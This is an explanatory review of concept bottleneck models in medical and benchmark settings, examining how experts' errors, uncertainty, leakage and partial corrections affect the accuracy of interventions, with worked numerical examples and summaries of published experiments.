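# Human uncertainty and error in expert interventions on concept bottleneck models

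## Concept bottleneck models and the assumption of a perfect expert

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that reaches a decision in two steps. It first predicts a set of concepts, which are human-readable attributes of the input, such as "bone spur present" in a knee X-ray. It then computes the decision from those concepts alone. In an intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept value with one they supply, and the model recomputes the decision. For example, a radiologist who finds a wrong concept can overwrite it.

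Interventions are one of the main reasons for building concept bottleneck models, but most tests of interventions involve no person. A program replaces the model's prediction for a concept with the dataset's label, and the researchers report how much the decisions improve. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023), the first study of human uncertainty in these models, pointed out that this assumes an "oracle", a person who is always right and always sure, whereas clinicians can be wrong or unsure.

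### The two parts and their training

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name. The idea itself is older. Researchers had used it around 2009 to recognise faces and animals, before ordinary neural networks overtook it in accuracy. Koh and colleagues write the model as

y = f(g(x))

where x is the input, g is a network that turns the input into k concept values, and f, the label predictor, turns those k values into the decision y. Since f receives nothing except the k values, everything the model uses from the image has to pass through them. To convert an ordinary network into a CBM, one resizes a layer to k units and adds a penalty that pulls each unit towards one annotated concept. The training data must therefore hold concept labels as well as final labels. At the time of use the model needs only the input.

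There are three ways to train the two parts. Independent training fits g to the recorded concept values and separately trains f to predict the label from those same values, so f receives g's predictions only when the model is in use. Sequential training fits g first and then trains f to predict the label from g's predictions, including any errors. Joint training fits both at once by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. A small λ favours label accuracy over concept accuracy, and a very large λ brings the result close to sequential training.

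The choice of training method matters because an intervention replaces a predicted concept value with a recorded one in the input to f. Independent training fits f to recorded values. Sequential and joint training fit it to the predictions of g, so f may handle true values less well. As expected, Koh and colleagues found on knee X-rays that the independent model did slightly worse than the other two with no interventions, but better once true values had replaced all ten predicted concepts.

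Training also affects leakage, the information about the label that concept representations carry beyond the concepts' true values. A predicted probability of 0.31 can differ from one of 0.28 for reasons unrelated to the concept, and f can learn to use the difference. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that joint and sequential training tend to cause more leakage than independent training. An expert who overwrites a leaky value with a 0 or 1 removes the extra information along with the error.

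Some leakage is a response to an incomplete concept set, one that does not contain everything needed to determine the label. If the diagnosis depends partly on how fast a lesion has grown, and no concept records growth, then even perfect values for all the concepts leave the diagnosis open. A strict CBM loses accuracy in this situation. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, proposed a remedy, the concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector and not by a single number. For every concept the network computes two vectors from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

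p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

To intervene, the expert sets p. If the model predicted 0.1 and the expert knows that the concept is present, the mixture changes from 0.1 · c⁺ + 0.9 · c⁻ to c⁺ alone. CEM training also replaces predicted probabilities with true ones at random (with a probability of 0.25 in the main experiments) to prepare the label predictor for corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that CEMs were up to 45 percentage points more accurate than CBMs with single-number concepts on an artificial task with an incomplete concept set. But the effect of a correction is harder to interpret in a CEM. Both vectors come from the image, so even after an intervention the label predictor uses image information that the expert can neither read nor edit.

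### A worked example

Consider an invented CBM for melanoma with three concepts: irregular streaks, a blue-whitish veil and an atypical pigment network. All three are patterns that dermatologists associate with melanoma when they look at a mole through a magnifying instrument. Let the label predictor be

risk = sigmoid(2 × streaks + 2 × veil + 1 × network − 2.5)

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For one mole the model predicts 0.1 for streaks, 0.2 for the veil and 0.9 for the network. The sum in the brackets is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.9 − 2.5 = −1.0, and the risk is 0.27. A dermatologist looks at the image, sees streaks and sets that concept to 1. The sum becomes 0.8 and the risk 0.69. In a clinic that takes a biopsy whenever the risk exceeds 0.5, the patient now gets one.

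If the dermatologist is mistaken and the streaks are actually a few fine hairs, the risk still rises from 0.27 to 0.69. The formula has no term for the dermatologist's reliability, and the 1 has replaced the model's own value of 0.1, which was close to the truth. Mistakes in the other direction are more dangerous. If the model had correctly predicted 0.9 for streaks, the risk would have been 0.65, and a dermatologist who wrongly set the concept to 0 would have lowered it to 0.23.

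A hard intervention sets a concept to 0 or 1, while a soft intervention sets it to a probability in between. A dermatologist who is 70 per cent sure of the streaks could enter 0.7, which gives a risk of 0.55. Such a number helps only if it is well calibrated, i.e. if stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. Of the moles for which this dermatologist says "70 per cent", about 70 in 100 should have streaks.

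Doubt can also be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so a trainee who has seen few examples of streaks may hesitate where a specialist would not. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from information missing in the input, as when the photograph is blurred or hair covers the edge of the mole. The trainee may resolve the doubt by asking a colleague, but a blurred photograph has to be retaken. A model that accepts only one number per concept cannot distinguish the two kinds of doubt, because it receives 0.5 in either case.

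### How Koh and colleagues tested interventions

One of the two datasets Koh and colleagues used came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative and had 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 patients. The task was to use ten concepts, such as narrowing of the joint space and bone spurs, to predict arthritis severity on a standard scale, which they reduced to four grades. They imagine a radiologist correcting the model, but their experiment used "an oracle that can query the true value of any concept". The oracle corrected concepts in the same order for every patient, and the researchers chose that order beforehand by checking on separate data which concepts helped most. Correcting just two concepts cut the typical error (root mean square error) from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

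For joint-space narrowing, the true values came from two readers who assessed each X-ray, with a procedure for settling some disagreements. A single reader supplied the values for all the other concepts. Because the corrections therefore came mostly from one person and not from a consensus, Koh and colleagues took the results as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone. They added that showing this would require careful human studies. The caution was justified, because the model had been trained on labels produced under the same reading rules, so it shared the simulated expert's conventions about what counts as a bone spur. A radiologist at another hospital, correcting the model live, might apply different conventions.

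The Initiative recorded findings other than joint-space narrowing only for participants who had at some point reached a certain grade of arthritis in at least one knee. Koh and colleagues, following an earlier analysis, entered zero for everyone else. For those patients, the oracle therefore supplied values that no reader had assessed, and the zeros partly revealed the grade that the model had to predict.

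The second dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 attributes, such as wing colour, kept after filtering. Crowdworkers rather than bird experts labelled the attributes, and they disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues removed this noise by majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. The oracle is therefore an unusually well-informed expert, because its answers describe the species the model is trying to identify rather than the individual bird. Interventions improved accuracy substantially, but a large gain required intervening on several groups of attributes, chosen in random order. Koh and colleagues called these results "still optimistic", because they depend on the assumptions that experts make no mistakes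 and that all birds of a species look alike.

In one of their experiments, however, giving the true concept values to a joint model for knee X-rays slightly increased its error. The model had a very small λ of 0.01, and the concept values it had learned no longer matched the real findings well.

### The same simulation in 2026

New medical papers still use recorded labels in place of a clinician's answers. The crudest method replaces every predicted concept with its recorded label at once. Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2024), in *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust*, did this for skin lesions "to simulate a scenario where a clinician intervenes". Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on harmless moles) rose from about 61 to 81 per cent on one dataset with one of their language models.

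In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) tested CBMs that diagnose breast masses, breast calcifications and lung nodules. They replaced a predicted concept with its recorded label only when the prediction fell on the wrong side of the threshold. This raised the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one, from 0.825 to 0.836 for masses, from 0.767 to 0.801 for calcifications and from 0.764 to 0.903 for lung nodules. Ma and Gilhuijs describe this as an idealised workflow and list as a limitation that it assumes prior knowledge of which concept predictions are incorrect.

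In *NeRD*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) test "clinician intervention" in skin diagnosis, comparing a sequential CBM with a language model that writes out its findings before the diagnosis. They corrected concepts only in test cases where the model had the diagnosis and at least one concept wrong. They argue that this mirrors a clinic where doctors review flagged, high-risk cases, but a clinic that could flag exactly the misdiagnosed patients would already know the diagnosis. The rule also leaves every correct diagnosis untouched, so the corrections could not lower accuracy. The CBM's accuracy rose from 78.99 to 83.04 per cent, or 16 more correct diagnoses on a test set of 395 cases. The researchers had corrected every wrong concept in 82 cases, and the CBM still misdiagnosed the other 66.

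*Beyond Explanation* (Thapa, Quest and colleagues, 2026), a Mayo Clinic study of ovarian ultrasound, uses an algorithm to choose the corrections. The algorithm receives the correct diagnosis, ranks the concepts by how strongly each one pushes the model towards that diagnosis, and tries values of 0 and 1 until the prediction flips. The chosen values need not be true of the patient. This is reasonable for the method's main purpose, finding weaknesses in a model and retraining it, but it provides little information about the bedside corrections that Thapa and colleagues mention as a possible future use.

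In *TRACE*, Tarek, Saber and colleagues (2026) built a CBM that compares two MRI scans of a patient with glioblastoma and sorts the response to treatment into four classes. They replaced up to eight concepts with reference values, either in order of measured benefit or at random. Without corrections, the model's macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and gives each class equal weight, was 0.477. Averaged over one to eight corrections, it rose to 0.576 with ordered corrections and fell to 0.392 with random ones. After more than two random corrections, the model did worse than with none, although every value was correct by the study's own standard. Tarek and colleagues attribute this to inconsistencies between related measurements when only some of them change.

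Their concept set also appears incomplete. When they applied the official response criteria directly to the reference values, the score was only 0.346. They suggest that the doctors who assigned the classes also weighed steroid use, clinical decline and disease that the scans cannot measure. The reference values also need qualifying, because they were measured from tumour outlines drawn by a segmentation program, not a radiologist.

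### Four claims inside the oracle assumption

These experiments treat the perfect expert as one assumption, but it is better to split it into four claims: the expert's value is correct, the expert is certain of it, the expert notices which concepts need correcting, and a correct value improves the decision. Any one can be false while the other three are true.

In the melanoma example, the assumption of correctness fails when a confident dermatologist mistakes hairs for streaks. Datasets differ in how much their labels hide such errors. Most of the knee labels came from one reader, whose errors are in the data. In the breast ultrasound study *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026), two readers with eight and nine years of experience labelled the images, and a third with sixteen years settled each disagreement. A simulation that uses those labels therefore gives a single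 clinician the panel's judgement.

Certainty is separate from correctness, because an expert can be right but unsure. A dermatologist who correctly suspects streaks but hesitates to enter a 1 may leave the model's 0.1 in place. The predicted risk then stays at 0.27, and the model never receives her judgement. A confident error does more damage, because the input contains no sign that it is wrong.

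The usefulness of an intervention also depends on which concepts the expert checks. A dermatologist's ability to recognise streaks doesn't help if they spend the available time on the veil. The CBM in the skin study by Yang and colleagues has 28 concept values per case, and they criticise such models because checking every value burdens clinicians. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a set of artificial benchmarks for CBMs, the value of interventions depends on which concepts and cases people attend to. Its simulated users are helped by a rule that picks the concepts most likely to change the prediction. In the tumour study, whether corrections helped or hurt depended on whether they were made in a well-chosen order or a random one.

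Correcting a concept value does not always improve the decision. Suppose the mole in the example is harmless and has streaks, but has neither a veil nor an atypical network. When the dermatologist correctly sets streaks to 1, the predicted risk rises from 0.27 to 0.69. Before the correction, the model's underestimate of streaks had more than offset its overestimates of the other two concepts. Correcting those as well would lower the risk to 0.38, which is still above 0.27, so even an expert who makes no errors would make this prediction worse. Lai and colleagues also measured this kind of harm with their adjudicated labels.

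## What can be calculated about a fallible expert

Of the four claims, correctness is the easiest to put into numbers. A hard intervention discards the model's estimate of a concept, so on the cases where an expert intervenes, the error rate for that concept becomes the expert's error rate. The intervention reduces errors only if

expert's error rate on those cases < model's error rate on those cases

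Whether an expert's answers reduce errors depends on how she compares with the model on the cases she is sent, not on average accuracy. Suppose a dermatologist misjudges streaks in 100 of 1,000 moles and the model in 150. If she answered for every mole, there would be 50 fewer errors. But a busy clinic sends her only the 200 moles on which the model is least sure, and these are hard for people too. The model misjudges 60 of them and she misjudges 70, so using her answers raises the total from 150 to 160. A trainee who misjudges 200 of the 1,000 moles is less accurate than the model on average, but if only 40 of those errors fall among the 200 doubtful moles, using the trainee's answers there lowers the total to 130.

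When the model is calibrated, its probability for the more likely answer is the accuracy an expert must exceed to reduce errors. Among moles with a probability of 0.9 for streaks, the answer "present" is wrong in 10 of 100. An expert who is right on 80 per cent of these moles would double the errors. At a probability of 0.6, the model is wrong in 40 of 100, and an expert with the same 80 per cent accuracy would halve the errors. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) give the equivalent comparison for whole decisions as the optimal rule in learning to defer, where a model either answers a case or passes it to a person. They add that a person can outperform an ideal model only with information the model lacks.

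### Combining the two opinions

Discarding the model's estimate is a choice, and Bayes' rule offers an alternative. Take 100 moles with a calibrated probability of 0.9, and an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not streaks are present. Ninety of the moles have streaks, and the expert wrongly answers "absent" for 18 of them. Ten have none, and the expert rightly answers "absent" for 8. Of the 26 moles that the expert calls "absent", 18 have streaks. In general, if p is the model's probability and a the expert's accuracy, the probability that the concept is present after the expert has answered "absent" is

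p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

which here is 0.18 / 0.26, or 0.69. A hard intervention would set the concept to 0. A soft intervention of 0.2, which honestly expresses the expert's doubt, would also be far too low, because it ignores the model's 0.9 just as completely. If the expert answers "present", the combined probability rises to 0.97. The combination falls on the expert's side of 0.5 exactly when a exceeds the model's confidence, which is the break-even condition again, but it also keeps a record of how much doubt remains.

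Kerrigan and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, worked out this method for labels with any number of classes. They first calibrate the model, then describe the person by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the person gives each answer for each true class. For a binary concept, two numbers determine the table. A cautious reader might report streaks in 60 per cent of the moles that have them and in 5 per cent of those that do not. If the model gives a probability of 0.5, this reader's "present" raises it to 0.92 and "absent" lowers it only to 0.30, whereas a hard intervention treats the two answers as equally conclusive.

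The method assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true value is known, the person's answer gives no further information about the model's prediction. Both may make mistakes, but not on the same cases more often than chance would produce. The assumption fails when the same features mislead both. Suppose the ten moles without streaks in the example all have fine hairs that look like streaks, and the hairs fool the expert in eight of them. The expert then answers "present" for 72 moles with streaks and 8 without. Of these 80 moles, 90 per cent have streaks, the same proportion as before the expert answered, yet the formula gives 97 per cent. The expert's "absent" is equally uninformative. It covers 18 moles with streaks and 2 without, which is again 90 per cent, but the formula gives 69 per cent.

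Nalisnick and colleagues call the resulting overconfidence double-counting. They prove that if the model already makes ideal use of the image, adding an informative person who sees the same image always makes the combined prediction miscalibrated. Their experiments support this. They varied the calibration of an image classifier on everyday photographs labelled by 145 people, and the best-calibrated version never gave the best combination. For photographs of skin lesions, they simulated the person with a second model. When that model received only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, the best-calibrated classifier gave the best combination. When it received the same image as the classifier, the worst-calibrated version gave the highest combined accuracy. A dermatologist who judges the same photograph as the model is closer to this last case than one who has examined the patient.

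A single accuracy figure also leaves out where the expert is strong. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the combined probability is in general not calibrated within the groups of cases the person can tell apart, because the confusion matrix averages over those groups. For example, the formula treats a reader who is excellent on sharp images and poor on blurred ones as mediocre on both.

In a CBM, each of the expert's answers can also be checked against the others. The model in Park (2026), *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, sorts images into hidden classes, each standing for a typical combination of concepts, such as "black wings and a black body". Each answer from the user makes the classes that fit it more probable, which updates the concepts the user has not touched. If the model is given the users' error rate, it discounts each answer accordingly, and an answer that conflicts with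 the rest has little effect. Park tested this by reversing each simulated answer with a fixed probability, and averaged the accuracy of the final decision over all stages from no corrections to a full set. With 20 per cent of answers wrong on the bird dataset CUB, the average was 82.3 per cent when the model treated every answer as correct and 93.7 per cent when it allowed for errors. With 10 per cent wrong, the figures were 95.9 and 97.4 per cent.

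Park's simulation favours the method because it gives the model the exact error rate and makes the simulated user's errors random, and therefore unrelated to the model's. Mistakes are also easy to detect in CUB, because Koh and colleagues' majority vote gives every bird of a species the same attributes and a few correct answers nearly determine the rest.

### Entering a probability is not averaging over possibilities

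Park also tried a simpler correction on an ordinary CBM with binary concepts. For a user who is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the correction enters 0.9 instead of 1 and 0.1 instead of 0. This raised average accuracy from 75.1 to 78.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, but lowered it from 92.9 to 83.4 per cent on the birds. Softening the input therefore does not reliably help, even when the number entered reflects the user's true error rate.

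Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Take the label predictor

risk = sigmoid(10(c₁ + c₂) − 15)

which works almost like the word "and". It gives 0.99 if both concepts are present and less than 0.01 otherwise. An expert is certain of the first concept and 70 per cent sure of the second. Entering c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.7 gives sigmoid(2), or 0.88. But the expert's belief is that there is a 70 per cent chance of being in the situation where the risk is 0.99, and a 30 per cent chance of being in the one where it is 0.01. The average of those risks is 0.70. The first calculation puts a half-present concept through the formula, although no patient has one.

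Entering the expert's probability directly can overstate or understate the average risk. If the expert is only 30 per cent sure that the second concept is present, entering 0.3 gives a risk of 0.12, while the average is 0.30. A clinic that treats patients with a risk above 0.2 would not treat this one if it relied on the lower figure. The gap is larger when the expert has no idea about either concept and enters 0.5 for both. The formula then gives 0.007, while averaging gives 0.25 if the concepts occur independently and 0.50 if they always occur together.

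The size of the gap depends on how sharply the label predictor bends between 0 and 1. The melanoma formula from the previous section bends only slightly, so a 70 per cent belief in streaks gives a risk of 0.55 by either method. Independent training does not prevent the gap, because a label predictor trained only on recorded 0s and 1s has no data to determine its output at 0.7. A concept embedding model has the same problem, because mixing its two vectors for a concept averages the label predictor's inputs rather than its outputs.

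Park distinguishes soft CBMs, which pass probabilities to the label predictor, from hard CBMs, which pass it complete sets of 0s and 1s and average the resulting decisions. With 112 binary concepts there are 2¹¹² such sets, so in practice a hard model averages over a small random sample. Park's model uses ten draws for each hidden class. As the example with two 0.5s shows, the average is right only if the model also accounts for which concepts tend to occur together.

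### Small errors across many concepts

Error rates that look low for one concept can be high for a whole case. If each of m concepts is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − (1 − e)^m

The table gives this chance for several concept set sizes. The two largest are from CUB and Yang and colleagues' skin model.

| Error rate per concept | 5 concepts | 10 concepts | 28 concepts | 112 concepts |
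|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 68% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 76% | over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 95% | over 99% |

Checking only some of the concepts can leave a high chance of error. With 28 concepts and a model that gets each one wrong 5 per cent of the time, a perfect expert who replaces ten values lowers the chance of at least one error from 76 to 60 per cent. If the expert is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the chance is 68 per cent. These figures assume that errors are independent, which makes them pessimistic, because real errors tend to cluster in difficult images. If all errors fell in the same images, an error rate of 5 per cent per concept would affect only 5 per cent of images.

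The effect of one wrong concept depends on the label predictor. In a rule such as "melanoma if streaks and veil and atypical network", one wrong value is enough to break the rule. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) compared such logical rules with weighted sums. The "experts" in the title are formulas, not people. With more than 100 concepts, the rule-based models were wrong in nearly 100 per cent of cases on CUB and CIFAR-10. As the researchers added concepts, the rule-based models became less accurate, while the weighted-sum models improved. The wrong values here came from the model, but a person's mistakes would break the rules in the same way.

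Weighted sums tolerate errors because each wrong value changes the total by only its own weight, and some errors cancel. Park's model predicts 96 per cent of the bird concepts correctly. If the errors were independent, all 112 values would be right in about 1 per cent of images, yet the model classifies the species correctly in 72 per cent. This tolerance also means that a single correction by an expert may have little effect.

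### How accurate the expert must be for the decision to improve

The calculations so far treat a true concept value as an improvement. The decision itself needs a second break-even condition. Let L_now be the average loss of the decision before the intervention, that is, its error on whatever scale the clinic uses. Let L_true be the loss with the true value entered and L_false the loss with the false one. An expert who is wrong at rate e, and whose mistakes are no more common in the cases where they do most damage, improves the decision on average if

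e < (L_now − L_true) / (L_false − L_true)

assuming that a false value is worse than a true one. With invented losses of 0.20 now, 0.15 with the true value and 0.40 with the false one, the expert may be wrong up to 20 per cent of the time. If the true value brings the loss down only to 0.19, the limit falls to about 5 per cent. And if the true value raises the loss to 0.21, no expert is accurate enough, because even a perfect one makes the decisions worse. Leakage and incomplete concept sets are the main reasons why a true value can bring so little, or do harm.

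### How leakage spoils a true correction

Training requires that each concept can be predicted from its part of the representation. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that this part may also contain other information. In the worst case, it could encode the whole image and still predict the concept perfectly. When the model stores a concept as an unbounded score, an intervention usually sets the score to the 5th percentile of its values in the training data for "absent" and the 95th for "present".

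Overwriting a leaky value can add false information as well as remove information. Suppose ulceration matters for the diagnosis but is not among a model's concepts. During joint training, the network might learn to give streaks a value of about 0.6 in moles without ulceration and 0.95 in moles with it. Both values mean "present". A dermatologist who sees streaks in a mole with the value 0.6 enters a 1. The label predictor then responds as it would to an ulcerated mole, and the predicted risk rises although she only confirmed the model's finding. Researchers can look for this effect by rounding a model's own concept values and feeding them to its label predictor.

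Almudévar and colleagues conclude that the extra information should be removed. Their training method adds a penalty that makes each part of the representation predictable from its concept alone, so that changing the part changes only the concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) objects that real concept sets are usually incomplete and that a model without leakage then discards information it needs. On a version of CUB with only 22 concepts, an independently trained CBM identified 47.6 per cent of birds. A hybrid CBM, which gives the label predictor the concepts plus 500 further unnamed values, identified 73.3 per cent, and its concept predictions were almost as accurate.

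The same paper reviews earlier arguments that leakage makes interventions unpredictable, and finds the evidence mixed. Some leaky models, including concept embedding models, gain at least as much from corrections as models with little leakage. Others gain almost nothing on the incomplete bird data, because the label predictor relies on the unnamed values and makes little use of the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes a category of benign leakage, which must meet two conditions. Sufficiency means that the unnamed values, known as the residual, hold all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the concepts. Localisation means that what a concept contributes to the decision stays in the part that an intervention changes. These properties are difficult to measure directly, so Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term, L_int, which is the loss on the decision after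 every concept is set to its true value. With a large weight on this term, the leaky models that had not responded to corrections began to do so.

### Intervention harm

Benign leakage, so defined, does not make true corrections safe. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, prove this with a precise definition of intervention harm. Let R(S) be the expected loss of the decision after the concepts in a set S have received their true values, and R(∅) the expected loss with no corrections. The harm is

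η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

and an intervention is harmful if η(S) is above zero. The residual keeps its old value throughout. Because the definition averages over all cases, it is stricter than the example of the harmless mole in the previous section. One patient for whom a correction backfires does not count as intervention harm if the correction helps on average.

By their Theorem 1, the harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely. The proof uses an artificial example with one known concept c and one unrecorded factor u, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The quantity to predict is y = c + b·u, where b > 1. The model's value for the concept, ĉ, is wrong with probability p. The residual z is 1 if ĉ and u differ and 0 if they are the same. The label predictor recovers u by comparing z with the concept value it receives, and then computes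 y.

Without an intervention, the label predictor always recovers u, because it compares z with the same ĉ that was used to compute z. The only error is the one in ĉ itself. Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and u = 0, so that y = 1, but the model wrongly predicts ĉ = 0. Since ĉ and u are both 0, z is 0, and the model predicts a label of 0, which is off by 1. An expert then correctly changes the concept to 1, but z remains 0, which means that the concept and u are the same. The label predictor therefore computes u as 1, although it had recovered u correctly before the intervention. It now predicts 1 + 3 = 4, which is off by 3.

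If the model misreads the concept in 10 per cent of cases, the expected squared error rises from 0.1 to 0.9. In general the harm is (b² − 1)p, which grows without limit as b grows. The share of wrong predictions, however, stays at 10 per cent, because the correction enlarges existing errors without creating new ones. The theorem's unlimited harm therefore depends on a loss that counts large errors more heavily than small ones. Such a loss suits a tumour measurement or a severity grade better than a yes-or-no diagnosis. The theorem also shows only that this harm is possible, not how often trained models store information in a way that allows it.

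The damage in this construction comes from leaving the residual unchanged. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that learns how concepts and residual values vary together. When an expert corrects a concept, the model also shifts the residual values that depend on it. The paper reports better predictions than competing models on incomplete concept sets, with interventions still effective. It also notes that a correction changes the residual little or not at all where the concept and residual are independent. In the artificial world above, ĉ and z are independent when taken across all cases, so a correction might not make the needed change to the residual.

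### Correcting some concepts and correcting all of them

An expert who faces dozens of concepts will correct a few and leave the rest. Verghese and colleagues therefore distinguish endpoint harm, which occurs after all the known concepts have received true values, from partial harm, which occurs at any earlier stage. L_int trains the model only for the endpoint, but the earlier stages can give the label predictor its most unusual inputs. If the predictor has learned that two findings nearly always occur together, correcting one and leaving the other produces a combination that was rare or absent in training. Tarek and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why random corrections to tumour measurements lowered their model's score.

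Verghese and colleagues propose a second training term:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

The penalty is zero when a further correction leaves the decision equally good or better, and positive when it makes the decision worse. The number of possible stages doubles with every concept, so the training program samples a few for each batch of data. The penalty is allowed to change the residual and the label predictor but not the concept predictions, because otherwise the model could reduce it by predicting the concepts less faithfully.

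The researchers first trained 10,500 models on artificial data with five known concepts and two to fifteen hidden ones, and checked all 120 orders in which an expert could correct the five. Without the terms L_int and L_mono, 84 per cent of the orders passed through a harmful stage. Adding L_int removed the endpoint harm but left partial harm, and adding L_mono as well cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7 per cent. Endpoint harm and the share of harmful orders increased as the label depended more on hidden concepts, but the largest partial harm did not.

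On CUB, they drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts and trained three hybrid CBMs on each set, one without the new terms, one with L_int and one with both terms. They tested 512 random orders of correction per model and measured harm as the increase in log loss, which is higher when a model gives the right species a lower probability. Average endpoint harm was 0.0198 without the new terms and −0.0019 with L_int, which means that a full set of corrections helped slightly in the second case. With L_int, however, 91.2 per cent of the orders still passed through a harmful stage, and harm at the worst stage averaged 0.0054. With both terms, these figures fell to 51.4 per cent and 0.0004. Accuracy without interventions was about 78 per cent for all three versions. The new terms made the concept predictions slightly less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.141 without them, 0.156 with L_int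 and 0.146 with both.

The percentages make the harms sound more serious than they are, because Verghese and colleagues counted a stage as harmful if the loss rose by more than 0.00000001. An increase of 0.0054 means the probability given to the right species falls by about half a per cent of its value on a typical image. That is negligible for birds, though an average this small can hide larger harm to particular images. Incomplete concept sets were associated with more harm on both datasets. This result is more useful for a clinic, since few medical concept sets contain everything relevant to a diagnosis.

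Every value entered in these experiments was correct. Both training terms push the label predictor to use correct values well, but a predictor that relies more on corrections may also rely more on mistaken ones. Verghese and colleagues did not test this.

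## Experiments with simulated experts and mislabelled training data

To measure the effects of mistaken corrections, researchers need a task whose correct answers they know for certain. Medical datasets don't meet this requirement because the people who label them can also make mistakes. Julian Skirzyński, Harry Cheon and colleagues therefore built artificial tasks for *Measuring What Matters*. In the task that represents decision support, a model sorts pictures of cartoon robots into two invented types, Glorps and Drents.

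### A task with a known rule

Each robot is a combination of body parts, and a formula sets how likely it is to be a Glorp. A closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears add 6 points each and pointy feet add 8, while knees cost 3 points and elbows 2. Subtracting 16.5 from the total gives the score, and then

P(Glorp) = sigmoid(4.2 × score)

For 92 per cent of robots this probability is above 0.99 or below 0.01, so anyone who knows all the parts can be almost certain of the type.

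The models use seven concepts, which are all the parts in the formula except elbows. Without elbows, even ideal use of the seven true values gives the right type for only about 93 per cent of robots. The models also detect knees no better than chance from their 32 by 32 pixel images. For about 31 per cent of robots, the other six concepts leave the score so close to zero that the best guess depends on the knees. A CBM can classify 78 per cent of these robots correctly with true knee values, but only 50 per cent with random ones. This alone lowers its overall accuracy from 93 to about 84 per cent. The standard CBM in the experiment scored 84.5 per cent without corrections, so nearly all its avoidable errors come from the knee concept.

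Skirzyński and colleagues compared three sources of corrections. The first always supplies the true value. The second, the simulated expert, is right 80 per cent of the time on every concept. The third is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which answers questions about a 224-pixel picture of the robot. A program chooses what to ask all three sources. It selects the robots for which an answer has more than a 20 per cent chance of changing the prediction, and asks about the most influential concepts, up to a limit of one, three or all seven per robot.

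### One answer from a fallible expert can be better than seven

The experiment compared the standard CBM, the concept embedding model (CEM), a probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) and an energy-based CBM (ECBM). ProbCBM represents each concept by a range of possible vectors to represent uncertainty. ECBM predicts the robot's type directly from the image until someone intervenes, and after that it uses the concept values. The table gives the percentage of robots each model classified correctly, averaged over ten runs, with standard errors between 0.3 and 1.6 percentage points.

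| Architecture | No corrections | Perfect, at most 1 | Perfect, all | 80% expert, at most 1 | 80% expert, all | Language model, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| CEM | 84.2 | 87.8 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 84.6 | 82.1 |
| ProbCBM | 86.8 | 87.2 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 84.3 | 82.3 |
| ECBM | 87.3 | 85.0 | 91.0 | 84.4 | 85.4 | 84.7 |

Perfect corrections bring the standard CBM close to the 93 per cent limit, and one correction per robot achieves almost all of that gain. The simulated expert's first answer also helps, raising accuracy to 88.6 per cent, but accuracy falls to 86.6 per cent with up to three answers and to 86.0 per cent with all seven. The concept that most often needs correcting is knees, which the model predicts no better than chance, so an answer that is right 80 per cent of the time is an improvement. Further answers replace values that the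 model already predicts well, with an error rate below the expert's 20 per cent. By the break-even condition from the previous section, a fallible expert should therefore answer fewer questions than a perfect one.

A black-box network trained on the same images without concepts reached 88 per cent. Even with the expert's best contribution, the CBM therefore performs only about as well as a model that needs no expert.

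For ProbCBM and ECBM, the simulated expert lowered accuracy at every limit. With up to three answers per robot, ProbCBM fell from 86.8 to 82.9 per cent and ECBM from 87.3 to 81.4. The expert's mistakes cause only part of this drop. Even a single true correction lowers ECBM's accuracy by 2.3 points, because it makes the model switch from the image to the concept values, most of which nobody has checked. An intervention on ProbCBM replaces a vector computed from the image with a fixed one for "present" or "absent". During training, ProbCBM fits these two vectors to its own detector, so for knees, which the detector cannot recognise, they are nearly identical. Correcting the knee concept therefore removes information from the image and adds almost none.

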